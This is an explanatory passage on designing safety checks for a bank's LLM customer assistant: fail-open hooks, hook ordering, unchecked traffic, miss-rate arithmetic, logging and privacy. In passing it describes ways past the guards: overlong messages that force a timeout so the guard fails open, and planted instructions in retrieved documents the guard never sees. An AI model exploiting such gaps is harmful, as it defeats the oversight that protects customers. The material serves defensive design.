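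```
def run(check, data, seconds, if_broken):
    try:
        verdict = check(data, timeout=seconds)
        if verdict not in (ALLOW, DENY):
            raise ValueError("unusable verdict")
    except Exception as error:
        log(check.name, status="failed", error=type(error).__name__)
        return if_broken
    log(check.name, status="completed", verdict=verdict)
    return verdict

run(topic_guard,  message,     seconds=1, if_broken=ALLOW)
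run(refund_guard, refund_call, seconds=5, if_broken=ESCALATE)
```

With `ESCALATE`, the code sends refund requests to an employee during an outage instead of refusing them. It logs only the error type because the full error message might contain the customer's text.

Failing open is riskier when someone can cause the failure on purpose. If a very long message makes the topic guard time out, an attacker can send one to bypass the guard. The bank could limit message length or fail closed for unusually long messages.

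*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a platform for scientific agents that run for days. The platform uses both policies. If a hook raises an exception, the platform logs the error and continues, because a faulty hook shouldn't end a run that has taken many hours. But if the sandbox that confines the agent's commands is unavailable, the platform refuses to run the command. The bank shouldn't copy the first rule for a hook that guards refunds, because a programming error would disable that hook while the assistant kept working.

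### When several hooks edit the same data

If the software runs hooks one after another, each hook receives the text as edited by the earlier ones. Suppose a guard model approves a customer's message and the next hook adds documents from the bank's records. The language model then reads documents the guard never received, including any instructions an outsider has planted in them. The bank should run the guard last, after any hooks that add or change text.

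If the hooks run at the same time instead, one can overwrite another's edit. Suppose one hook masks the card number and another translates the customer's message into English. Both start from the original message, so if the software keeps whichever edit arrives last, the translation can replace the masked text and restore the card number.

The framework in *Harness as a Language* rejects conflicting edits that it can't combine and raises an error. The customer may then get no answer, but a conflict can't silently undo the mask.

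A guard that runs at the same time as the editing hooks would also check the original text instead of the edited version. The framework has a separate event for this, after it combines the edits but before the operation starts. A hook there receives the edited input and can still stop the run. The bank could attach its masking and translation to the earlier event and its guard to the later one, though it would still have to make sure the two edits don't conflict.

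*Research-Native by Construction* describes a platform where several hooks may try to add a warning for the model in the same turn. The platform sends at most one, chosen by priority, to avoid overloading the model with reminders. A safety rule shouldn't depend on such a warning, because the platform may send a different one.

### Traffic that never reaches a check

*Research-Native by Construction* points out that a check that never runs looks from the outside like one that always passes. Nothing crashes, and the bank may take the lack of flags as good news. The cause could be a hook that a developer registered incorrectly, a new tool whose name the filter doesn't match, or an application that calls the model provider without going through the gateway.

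These gaps add to the miss rate. Let c be the share of traffic that reaches a check, d the share of those cases in which the check fails open, and m its miss rate when it works:

```
overall miss rate = 1 - c * (1 - d) * (1 - m)
```

If 97% of traffic reaches the check, 2% of its runs fail and it misses 10% of the harmful cases it examines, the overall miss rate is 14.4%. This assumes that harmful cases are equally common in checked and unchecked traffic. They could be more common in the unchecked traffic if attackers discover the gap.

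The bank can look for gaps by comparing counts. If the provider bills it for 10,400 model calls in a day and the request check logged 10,000 runs, 400 calls need an explanation. Some may be retries after an error, but others may come from an application that bypasses the gateway. The bank can also compare the refund payments in its ledger with the runs of the refund check.

A team can also regularly send test messages that every check should flag, such as one with a fake card number, through each application and tool. If nothing flags the message, someone should investigate, even if the checking service reports no errors. Unlike a matching count, which shows only that the check ran, a test message also shows that the check's verdict had an effect.

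### Recording enough to trace a miss

When a customer reports that the assistant revealed her address, the bank has to find out which step failed. The logs therefore need one ID that connects all the steps of a request, and different information from each stage:

| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before the model call | Source of each text, fields that hooks changed, verdict and score |
| Model call | Model requested, model that answered, version of the system instructions |
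| While the answer streams | Position of any flag and of the last text delivered |
| After the response | Verdict, score, threshold and what the software did |
| Tool call | Arguments, verdict, result and any approval by an employee |

The same leak can have several explanations. If the response check has no entry, it never ran. If its status is "failed", it may have failed open. A score of 0.48 with a threshold of 0.5 suggests the threshold is too high, although lowering it would also produce more false alarms. If the check flagged the answer but the customer still received it, the error is in the software that should have blocked the answer.

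The log can distinguish these cases only if it records runs that found nothing as well as those that raised a flag. In *Harness as a Language*, every operation opens a record that always closes as completed, aborted or failed. The platform in *Research-Native by Construction* goes further by copying tool results word for word into a log that it can add to but not edit. At the bank, such a log would show whether the lookup returned the wrong address or returned two addresses and the model chose the wrong one.

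The log should record which model answered, because it may not be the one the software requested. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus as a judge, but a different version answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the field recording which model had handled the call. A bank that doesn't save this field could spend days looking for a change in its own code.

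### The privacy cost of logs and outside checks

A complete log contains the data the checks are supposed to protect. If the masking hook logs the original message next to the edited one, the log contains the card number, and more employees may be able to read the log than can view the customer's account. The bank should log the masked text and the fact that the hook replaced a number.

Replacing a card number with an ordinary hash, a code computed from the digits, doesn't protect it well. If someone can read the last four digits of a 16-digit card in the log and knows the six that identify the bank, only a million combinations remain, and the card's check digit rules out nine-tenths of them. A computer can try the remaining 100,000 almost instantly. A hash that also uses a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays out of the logs.

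Outside checking services receive customer data too. When Gray Swan's Cygnal service checks a response, LiteLLM also sends it the conversation and any tool results in the request, so a bank that checks only responses still shares its customers' questions and account records with Gray Swan. Developers can leave out system messages or tool results, but the model's answer is always sent. Without the tool results, Cygnal can't compare an address in the answer with the record it came from. The bank could do that comparison in its own software and use Cygnal only for the remaining checks.

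The bank can also limit how long it keeps the text. Verdicts, scores and version numbers contain little personal data and are useful for months. The full text is most valuable for flagged exchanges and failed checks, but any problems the checks missed are in unflagged exchanges. If the bank deletes the text of unflagged exchanges after a week and a customer complains after a month, it will know that the response check passed the answer but not what the answer contained.
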